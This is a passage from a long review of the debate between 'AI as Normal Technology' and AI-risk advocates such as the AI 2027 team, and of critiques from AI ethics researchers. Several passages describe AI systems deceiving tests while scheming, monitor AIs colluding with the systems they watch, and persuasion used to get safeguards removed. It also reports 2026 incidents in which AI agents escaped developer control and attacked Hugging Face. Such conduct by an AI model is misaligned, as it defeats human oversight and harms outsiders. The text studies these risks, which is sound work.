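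Learning by practice is also slower outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from the crashes.

In their separate argument about safety, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think a disaster would also require capable systems to acquire power and people to then lose control of them. Advocates doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from acquiring power, so they try to give the systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop systems from acquiring power, using methods such as audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", the rule that a system gets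 only the access its task requires. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends a policy of resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Its proposals include early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defenses in areas such as cybersecurity. It opposes attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few models. The paper acknowledges that releasing models openly helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. It advises governments to encourage openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

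Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions but give no probabilities. They expect high-stakes uses of AI to keep spreading slowly and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They predict that companies whose AI is poorly controlled will lose business, and that regulators will act where this pressure is not enough. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

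In a footnote to their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole view was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, reports second-hand that one of them, apparently Narayanan, would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. An impressive new model would not count as evidence against their view, since they already expect rapid progress in the laboratory.

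### Six disputed theses

The fullest answer to *AI as Normal Technology* is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in the summer of 2025 by Scott Alexander and others on the team behind *AI 2027*. It disputes six theses and quotes the original essay at length before most of its objections, so readers can compare the two.

The first thesis is that AI will spread slowly. Alexander's team thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, and that the boldest will set the pace. A hospital holds long meetings before buying a sepsis tool, but a doctor can start using a chatbot on their own. The team cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix routine uses with risky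 ones. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

The gap between 12 and 76 percent suggests that the surveys used different questions or reached different doctors. The essay's prediction is about how often doctors hand over a decision, and neither survey measures that. Alexander's team argues more convincingly that AI companies, governments and armies could change the world with AI long before hospitals do, and that an AI company needs nobody's permission to use its newest model in its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor expressly left military AI out of their essay and did not return to it in the guide.

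Alexander's team also denies that real-world practice sets a strict speed limit. They argue that driving can't inherently require decades of practice, because a teenager learns it in a few months. They attribute the difference between teenagers and self-driving cars to data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example, and see no reason why AI should remain worse than people at this or stop improving once it matches them. This answers the example of self-driving cars well, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that some knowledge requires experiments on people and institutions. A better learner may need fewer patients in a drug trial but must still wait five years to see a five-year effect.

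The teams differ most over AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander's team calls this its key disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor had given it little space. They explained in the guide that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. Alexander's team thinks it can, because a superintelligent AI could, for example, influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The teams are at least disputing the same question here, though neither has much evidence.

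The third thesis is that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no single scale measures the intelligence of different species, and that what matters is power over one's surroundings. Alexander's team replies that "size" is just as hard to define, since a snake can be both longer and thinner than a person, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. This answers the complaint about measurement, but the team's response to the prediction about forecasting and persuasion is weaker. The team takes the prediction to mean that human abilities have reached a biological maximum, and objects that evolution on the savanna never selected people for accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had devoted a section of their essay to the opposite view, that people owe their abilities to tools and knowledge. This part of the reply is therefore at step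 3 on the scale of engagement, because it answers a version of the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

But the correction doesn't answer a better objection from Alexander's team. They point out that forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, and ask why the current best should be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of calculation, so good data, training and simple software come close to the best possible forecasts. This answers the objection, but they offer no measurement to support it. Alexander's team concedes in a footnote that forecasting may be near its limit.

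On control, Alexander's team agrees that monitoring and restricted access would work for systems of roughly human ability, and might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. They compare a superintelligent adversary to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own employees are loyal, which is their analogy for alignment. The analogy understates Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, because spy agencies also divide up secrets to limit the harm a disloyal employee can do, and least privilege is the same idea. The underlying disagreement is over the third thesis, and whether AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. Control may be enough if it doesn't, but Narayanan and Kapoor's list of methods was not designed for AI that does.

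The objection to the fifth thesis is the strongest of the six. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how the future will unfold. Alexander's team replies that forecasters can't agree on nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. The team adds that nobody has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take that danger seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer either point in the guide.

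Alexander's team then goes too far. It compares the essay to the early dismissal of COVID-19 and suggests that the essay treats great uncertainty as proof of safety, though the team admits that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations" to ignore speculative risks. Whoever should carry the burden of proof, Narayanan and Kapoor do propose action. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and several of their policies would help against a misaligned system.

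Narayanan and Kapoor's last thesis is that it is neither necessary nor useful to plan for a world beyond the one they describe, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have planned for computers. Alexander's team, which says it is guessing, puts that next stage 50 to 100 years away and lists problems that earlier generations should have tackled sooner, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. The team rightly objects that the essay gives no dates. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they are concrete where they can be, and that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. Their reply doesn't explain why a government shouldn't prepare for a danger it cannot date, though it does explain why they wrote no scenario for 2045. Both teams want such preparation, and Alexander's describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies."

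### The guide of September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Alexander for a good-faith effort but declined to reply point by point, because they thought he had misidentified the source of the disagreement and that they would only talk past him in turn. They did answer him on diffusion, self-improvement and forecasting, and offered moderated conversations, having already held eight to ten in a year. A reader can reasonably regret the missing replies, especially on speculative risk. The guide reaches step 4 of the scale on the topics it covers.

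Much of the guide corrects misreadings of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reading that "normal" means predictable, and point to harms that surprised most observers, such as the effects of flattering chatbots on some users' mental health. They also deny being AI skeptics, since their expectations about jobs are at the more aggressive end of economists' predictions. They found it odd that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. Some of the confusion comes from the title. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, expected the phrase to produce "constructive misinterpretation." Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate, but would not have signaled that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence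 view.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* because each is a set of beliefs about cause and effect that support one another. Combining beliefs from both may produce a contradiction. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale."

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Narayanan and Kapoor write later in the guide. Their economic argument is that better AI will not remove the barriers to its spread, while their safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment. They acknowledge that these arguments barely overlap, so a person can coherently accept one and reject the other. Someone could expect hospitals and factories to change over decades and still fear that AI companies will lose control of the systems inside their own laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor's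 own account allows this middle position.

### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025, authors from both teams attended a workshop where the participants spent two days looking for predictions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk in November 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In its eleven points, "strong AGI" means systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply.

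| Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | How close strong AGI is |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether companies can develop it in the laboratory, or only through slow feedback from the world |
| 3. AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much such scores reveal about real work |
| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then, such as booking a flight | Whether these failures will end within about ten years or last much longer |
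| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls will work on strong AGI |
| 7. Today's AI must not run critical systems on its own | Whether future systems could, once people have good evidence of their safety |
| 8. AI developers should be transparent and accept independent audits | – |
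| 9. Governments need their own technical expertise | – |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | – |
| 11. Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would produce an explosion in capabilities |

The first two points are smaller concessions than they appear. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accept the normal technology view only up to the moment that concerns them most. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology but doubt that it is near. The second point still makes their view testable, because they say it will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for the arrival of strong AGI, all later than their April estimates.

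The third point rules out benchmark results, which people often cite as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that an AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly even the ARC-AGI puzzles, without being able to replace people at work. Neither a record score nor a failed test therefore shows whether they are right.

The agreement on alignment is more substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement that AI systems will probably remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. The *AI 2027* team agreed not to rely on alignment as the last line of defense.

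### How well the critics answer the case for losing control

Alexander's team answered Narayanan and Kapoor at length, sometimes missing the target. Narayanan and Kapoor's own treatment of the advocates is more selective.

"AI as Normal Technology" begins with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything on Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. The paper replies that a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down as soon as it stole some or ignored traffic laws, long before anyone trusted it with something important. If the paper stopped there, it would be answering only a weak version of the safety argument, but it goes on to discuss deceptive alignment, another name for the scheming that Belrose and Pope discussed. A scheming system would pass small tests as part of its deception, so passing them wouldn't show that it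 was safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is "a mere engineering problem", which developers can address with tests, AI that detects deception, inspection of a system's internal workings and defenses outside the system. This addresses a version of the argument that advocates would accept, but only in a few sentences. Alexander's team responds that if the AI systems doing the detecting are also misaligned, they may side with the system they are supposed to watch, as the American and Chinese systems do in the worst ending of *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that simpler and more reliable systems oversee the more capable ones, which would help only if the simpler systems can recognize what the capable ones are doing.

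Advocates also worry that competition will push people to hand over control, because cautious companies lose. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in more detail, arguing that races to cut safety are old and that regulators ended them in meatpacking, mining and aviation. Among makers of self-driving cars, the careful Waymo prospered while the more careless Cruise and Uber's unit failed. They concede that social media went worse, because its harms are hard to trace to a product. But they leave out an AI race between armies, which alarms many advocates most.

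Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control also depends, more than a reader might notice, on their prediction that AI will not become superhuman at persuasion. Audits, access limits and circuit breakers all depend on people to keep them in place, and a system that could talk those people into removing them would not need to break anything. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control becomes much more tractable "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern."

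Narayanan and Kapoor also get some of their opponents wrong. They list a ban on open models among the policies that would keep AI in few hands. Alexander's team calls this a straw man, because almost no safety group wants to ban open models while leaving the companies' own models alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI safety research neglects questions that matter more on the normal technology view. Alexander's team answers that papers on bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment at the major AI conferences by at least ten to one. This refutes the claim only if research on bias counts as safety research.

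### The 2026 replies and the summer's incidents

In 2026 the blogger oliviahelens reopened the dispute with *AI is Not Normal Technology*. A reader remarked that it repeated the reply from Alexander's team, which oliviahelens had found only after publishing. But several of its arguments are new.

One objection to "AI as Normal Technology" is that slow change does not make a technology normal. A transformation can take fifty years and still be unlike any before it, so even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, they have not shown that electricity is the right comparison. They would probably answer that they only want people to treat AI like other powerful technologies. But that advice assumes the comparison holds, so the objection does address their claim.

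A second argument concerns the word "human." Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI. For oliviahelens this is nearly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves the team that uses it. But it can become false, as chess shows. After losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which people and programs played as partners, and for years he maintained that these teams beat the best program alone. By about 2013, according to oliviahelens, the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to speed. But AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached about 90 percent accuracy where people had stalled at around 40, and oliviahelens doubts that speed explains that. The AlphaFold result weakens their account of why AI alone can match or beat people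 working with AI, though they predicted only that such tasks would be relatively few.

On biological weapons, oliviahelens is less careful, saying that Narayanan and Kapoor ignore how AI could help people make deadly pathogens. But they had argued that the best place to stop such people, whatever help they got from AI, is where they buy materials and order genetic sequences. That approach may be inadequate, but oliviahelens does not explain why.

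Narayanan and Kapoor also kept publishing. *At a glance*, their list of main essays, includes one from May 2026 on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and one from June titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't." That summer, AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control, most prominently in the attack on Hugging Face.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a response published in September, describes a split between AI safety researchers, who largely saw a crisis for alignment, and security professionals, who saw companies neglecting basic precautions. The paper agrees with the security professionals that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it agrees with the safety researchers that preventing future incidents is not a solved problem.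 It calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and for more research on control, usable tools and organizational standards that make companies adopt them.

A year earlier, in the guide, they had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. Now they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough. They have kept the strategy but are less confident that it will be easy. They devote the last part of the essay to how their views on safety have changed, which is the kind of account that step 5 asks for. They attribute the change to new evidence, though, which is different from conceding that their opponents' arguments had been right all along.

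### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor had summarized their thesis by saying that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The summer's events tested that claim fairly directly, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation, before any customer used them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that an agent with internet access is in effect deployed. But that would mean AI companies deploy their systems whenever they use them internally, which would make the companies themselves among the fastest adopters, as Alexander's team had argued.

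The incidents are less clear evidence for their claim that badly behaved systems fail early tests. The agents misbehaved in testing, where developers could notice and respond, which fits the claim. But the test harmed an outsider, so it was not the safe early stage they assume. The incidents also don't show whether a system could behave well in every test and become dangerous later.

Narayanan and Kapoor have named recursive self-improvement as a reason to reconsider their view, but whether it has begun is in dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry." In August, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed an essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research." Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do such research in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering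 for research questions taken from unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Amodei has inside knowledge but also a company to promote, though he was arguing for a slower pace. The study covers only two cases, and engineering is a large part of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have not specified how much automation would count as recursive self-improvement, so both sides can read the same evidence as support.

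Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting. That prediction has not failed yet, but it looks less secure as language models improve. Citing the Forecasting Research Institute, oliviahelens reports that language models have overtaken the median member of the public but remain about 20 percent behind superforecasters. The institute's trend line projects that they will catch up by mid-2027. Matching individual superforecasters would not refute the prediction, but it would fail if the trend continued for another year or two after that.

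The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. As evidence that it is already failing, oliviahelens cites suicides linked to chatbots and a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the suicides don't show that AI manipulates people better than a skilled human does. Narayanan and Kapoor had also discounted tests in which an AI persuades people to give money to charity, because people often do that willingly, so even an AI that raised more than professional fundraisers would not clearly count against them. A decisive experiment would require an AI to try to persuade people to do themselves serious harm, which no ethical researcher would attempt, so the best evidence may have to come from records of fraud.

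## The exchange with AI ethics and fairness researchers

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute advocates' predictions. Many AI ethics researchers go further and object to making extinction a leading topic. They argue that this focus takes money and attention away from people AI already harms and attributes abilities to AI that real products lack. They also argue that the word "alignment" obscures the question of whose values count, and that the movement's ideas have troubling origins. Advocates have answered some of these objections much better than others.

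### Distraction

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its strongest argument was that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race to develop AI and investors to fund it, and let technology executives dominate the debate over how to regulate their own products. David Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, has added that politicians can talk about distant dangers to cover their failure to deal with present ones. Such talk can also draw attention and money away from present dangers without anyone intending it, because legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets.

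In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of these supposed effects exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it harms work on present problems. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in earlier debates, where they usually played down the dangers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

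This responds to the mechanism that *Nature* described, so it probably belongs at step 4 of the scale of engagement, although the authors say they weren't trying to reproduce any one critic's reasoning. Part of their evidence, Newsom's earlier veto, no longer shows much because California adopted a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models in September 2025. They also concede that the two aims can compete, since cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter.

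Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, replied to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. Price accuses *Nature* of dismissing the warnings of leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on the other side. This is a good reply to the editorial's phrase "fearmongering narratives", which he quotes, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget. An ethics researcher could agree that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention and still want most of the money spent on harms that are certain. Price thinks a single community working on both would waste less,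 but he writes only a few sentences about money.

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 participants for three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content.

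Participants then rated the risks and benefits. In the third study they thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The table shows the difference between people who read about catastrophe and people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
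| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. The exception was the second study, where worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). This drop did not recur in the third study. Judging by that study's reported P value, the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

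The title is still stronger than the experiments justify. People can give every danger a high rating, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in the first two studies, which force a choice, but they base their main results on ratings. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi reasonably concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". But the editorial was mainly about who influences governments and what laws cover, which the experiments didn't measure.

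The evidence on whether concern about extinction crowds out attention to other harms in policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, even though extinction was getting unusual attention at the time. At the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one dealt with harms to democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers explained that other international bodies were already working on those harms. In the press, extinction has not crowded out much. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories in news coverage from 27 countries, well behind social and legal risks.

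The Ford Foundation gave $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025), a paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That shows safety research is well funded, but Open Philanthropy might not otherwise have spent that money on bias. To show that safety research distracts funders from ethics, someone would have to find funders who cut ethics grants to pay for safety.

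Loi and colleagues have better evidence on political access. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. A senator's attention is limited, but Loi and colleagues don't show that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but has withdrawn it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, quotes him saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared. He also gave up the policy version of the argument, because the safety and ethics coalitions had benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is a clear case of a critic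 reaching step 5.

The post then makes the reverse accusation, that ethics concerns have made "safety" a toxic word in Washington and so damaged the case about extinction, but it offers no data for this. It also claims the experiments show that warnings of catastrophe increase concern about immediate harms, an effect that held up after correction only in the first study.

Some people who work on public communication about AI now see talking about present harms as a useful way to raise public concern. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilization, and they think concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

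### Systems that do not work

Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022) that many AI products don't work, and that debates about whether they are ethical or aligned skip this problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the paper as an example of confrontation with the safety field, since fears of losing control assume systems that work. The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized is a failure of this kind. A hospital that relies on it endangers patients because the tool works poorly, and research on controlling powerful systems won't protect them.

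Salvaggio, an artist who works with AI's glitches, adds that belief in AGI is itself harmful. When a chatbot misleads someone, one group sees a faulty calculation and another sees a deceptive machine. He thinks the first description makes people trust the system less, while the second supports the companies' promise of power. People who expect superhuman AI within ten years may then give today's brittle systems jobs they can't do. An advocate would object that calling a machine deceptive also gives people a reason not to trust it.

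Advocates usually reply that their argument concerns future systems, as Yoshua Bengio does to people who consider human-level AI impossible. But Raji's claim is about products already in use, so as an answer to her this reply would be step 3. *AI 2027* came closer to answering her in its joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which agreed that today's AI must not run critical systems on its own. That accepts much of what Raji wants in practice, although the agreement came from a discussion with different critics.

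The functionality critique is a weaker objection to the loss-of-control argument now than it was in 2022. A system can be bad at predicting sepsis and still be good at breaking into computers, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face. Raji's warning about products that don't work is as relevant as before, because companies still sell them.

### Whose values?

Companies and researchers often describe alignment as making AI follow "human values". Loi and colleagues object that this framing treats superintelligence as inevitable, so people ask only how to align it and stop asking which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints. The phrase also hides conflicts between groups. For example, a police department and the neighborhood it watches may want opposite things from the same camera system.

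The problem already arises in ordinary engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased language models against marginalized groups. Developers who made a model safer by one measure also decided, perhaps without noticing, whose speech was acceptable.

One reply from advocates is that control has to come first. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, people who worry about the wrong person or country being in charge tend to assume that AI will do what its owners want, which nobody knows how to ensure. If a powerful system follows no human's values, it hardly matters whose values its makers chose. This is a sound answer to someone who thinks the choice of values is the whole problem. However, solving alignment would make that choice more urgent, because whoever controlled the system would then get what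 they wanted. The post acknowledges that measures against one danger can worsen the other and says people have to solve both. But it names no ethics researchers, so it's hard to place between steps 3 and 4, and it doesn't discuss the values companies are already building into their chatbots.

Another answer is coherent extrapolated volition, under which AI would do what wiser versions of ourselves would want. This proposal allows for disagreement, but it gives guidance only where those wiser selves would agree, and many ethics researchers doubt that they would.

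The two fields argue most directly about moral reasoning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 30 percent of the papers that discuss the other field's positions at length deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of those that don't engage with the other field. Some of these papers use a safety method, such as training a model on written principles, to address whose principles the model should follow. Others express doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target.

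### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined TESCREAL as a label for seven overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They include hopes of enhancing the human body and settling space, a commitment to doing good by careful calculation, and the view that moral decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future.

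In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist in the movement to build it. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because it has no defined task. In other essays, Torres argues that someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake can justify neglecting or harming people alive today, and asks "what exactly is off the table" for a person who is protecting paradise.

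*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply by the writer Ozy Brennan, concedes that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that opposing camps share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay costs lives, yet both assume that AI will shape the future decisively and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared faith in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all seven, when many effective altruists fear AI without accepting transhumanism.

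Most of the essay answers the moral claim. Torres criticizes Bostrom for arguing that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Brennan replies that analytic moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists or longtermists acting on theirs. Brennan adds that caring about future people is ordinary, since climate policy mostly protects people who haven't been born. The large effective altruist funders support both present and future causes, and Brennan thinks this makes sense even if the future matters overwhelmingly, because good opportunities to help it may run out. In Brennan's view, the real dispute is factual, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will work on AI, while someone who doesn't may work on climate change.

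This reaches step 4, because Brennan quotes Torres's argument before answering it. The answer is incomplete, though, since Torres asks what the theory permits and Brennan mostly describes how its believers behave. Brennan says that believers stop before the extreme conclusions, a choice they call "getting off the crazy train", and admits that it's hard to find a principled place to stop. Torres could fairly reply that a movement is concerning if its members can't explain where they would stop.

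The essay ends by attacking Torres's own proposals. Torres has called for an end to technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies on ventilators. The question is fair, but it doesn't answer Torres's critique, which could be right even if the proposals are terrible.

Brennan never mentions eugenics, so the essay is at step 0 on the historical claim. It also leaves out the argument about testing. Brennan explains in a footnote that the essay deals mainly with Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru. Advocates could easily accept the point about testing, since the lack of reliable tests is one of their own reasons for alarm. The historical claim is harder to answer. An idea's origins don't make it false, and instrumental convergence would be no less valid if a eugenicist had thought of it. But Gebru and Torres also say that eugenicist attitudes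 still affect which systems companies build and whom those systems hurt, a claim that only evidence about today's laboratories and their funders could settle.

### What ethics researchers say about losing control

Brennan addressed the critics' moral argument but not their historical one. The critics have been selective too. In 2021 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the dangers of large language models. The pause letter of March 2023 cited it, and DAIR (2023) published their response within days. They welcomed some of the letter's recommendations, including ways to tell real media from synthetic, which they had already proposed. But they objected that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said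 in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

On loss of control, their response is mostly at step 2. They call the "powerful digital minds" in the letter imaginary and connect the Future of Life Institute to a vision of posthumans in space. They go further when they argue that describing software as a mind shifts responsibility from the companies to the machine. That is a good reason to hold companies liable, but it doesn't refute the advocates' argument, which requires only a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, whether or not it has a mind. However, the letter asked whether we should risk losing control of civilization without giving much of an argument that we might, so they had little to answer.

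In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "doomers", who fear superintelligence, and "boosters", who promise it, as two sides of the same coin, since both take the technology's power for granted. Their main objection to the doomers is that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, so they are not an early form of general intelligence. This answers the doomers' argument and not just the people who make it, because its later steps require capable systems. But the objection then depends entirely on this claim about capability, and an advocate can reply that a program may find and exploit a security hole without understanding anything in the human sense.

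Loi and colleagues engage most closely with how advocates reason. They argue that advocates treat superintelligence as inevitable, and quote Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that his company knows how to build AGI. This description fits Altman better than it fits the advocates who want governments to stop the research, since trying to stop it would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable. It also doesn't fit Carlsmith, who estimated the probability that such systems would arrive instead of assuming they would.

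Their better argument is that if someone multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They add that the 1 percent is only an opinion, since no one has observed repeated trials. Price had already answered the second point. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and people who must decide have to use rough estimates. On the first point, advocates don't need to count future people. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive means 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to make the risk a priority for anyone who multiplies probabilities by lives.

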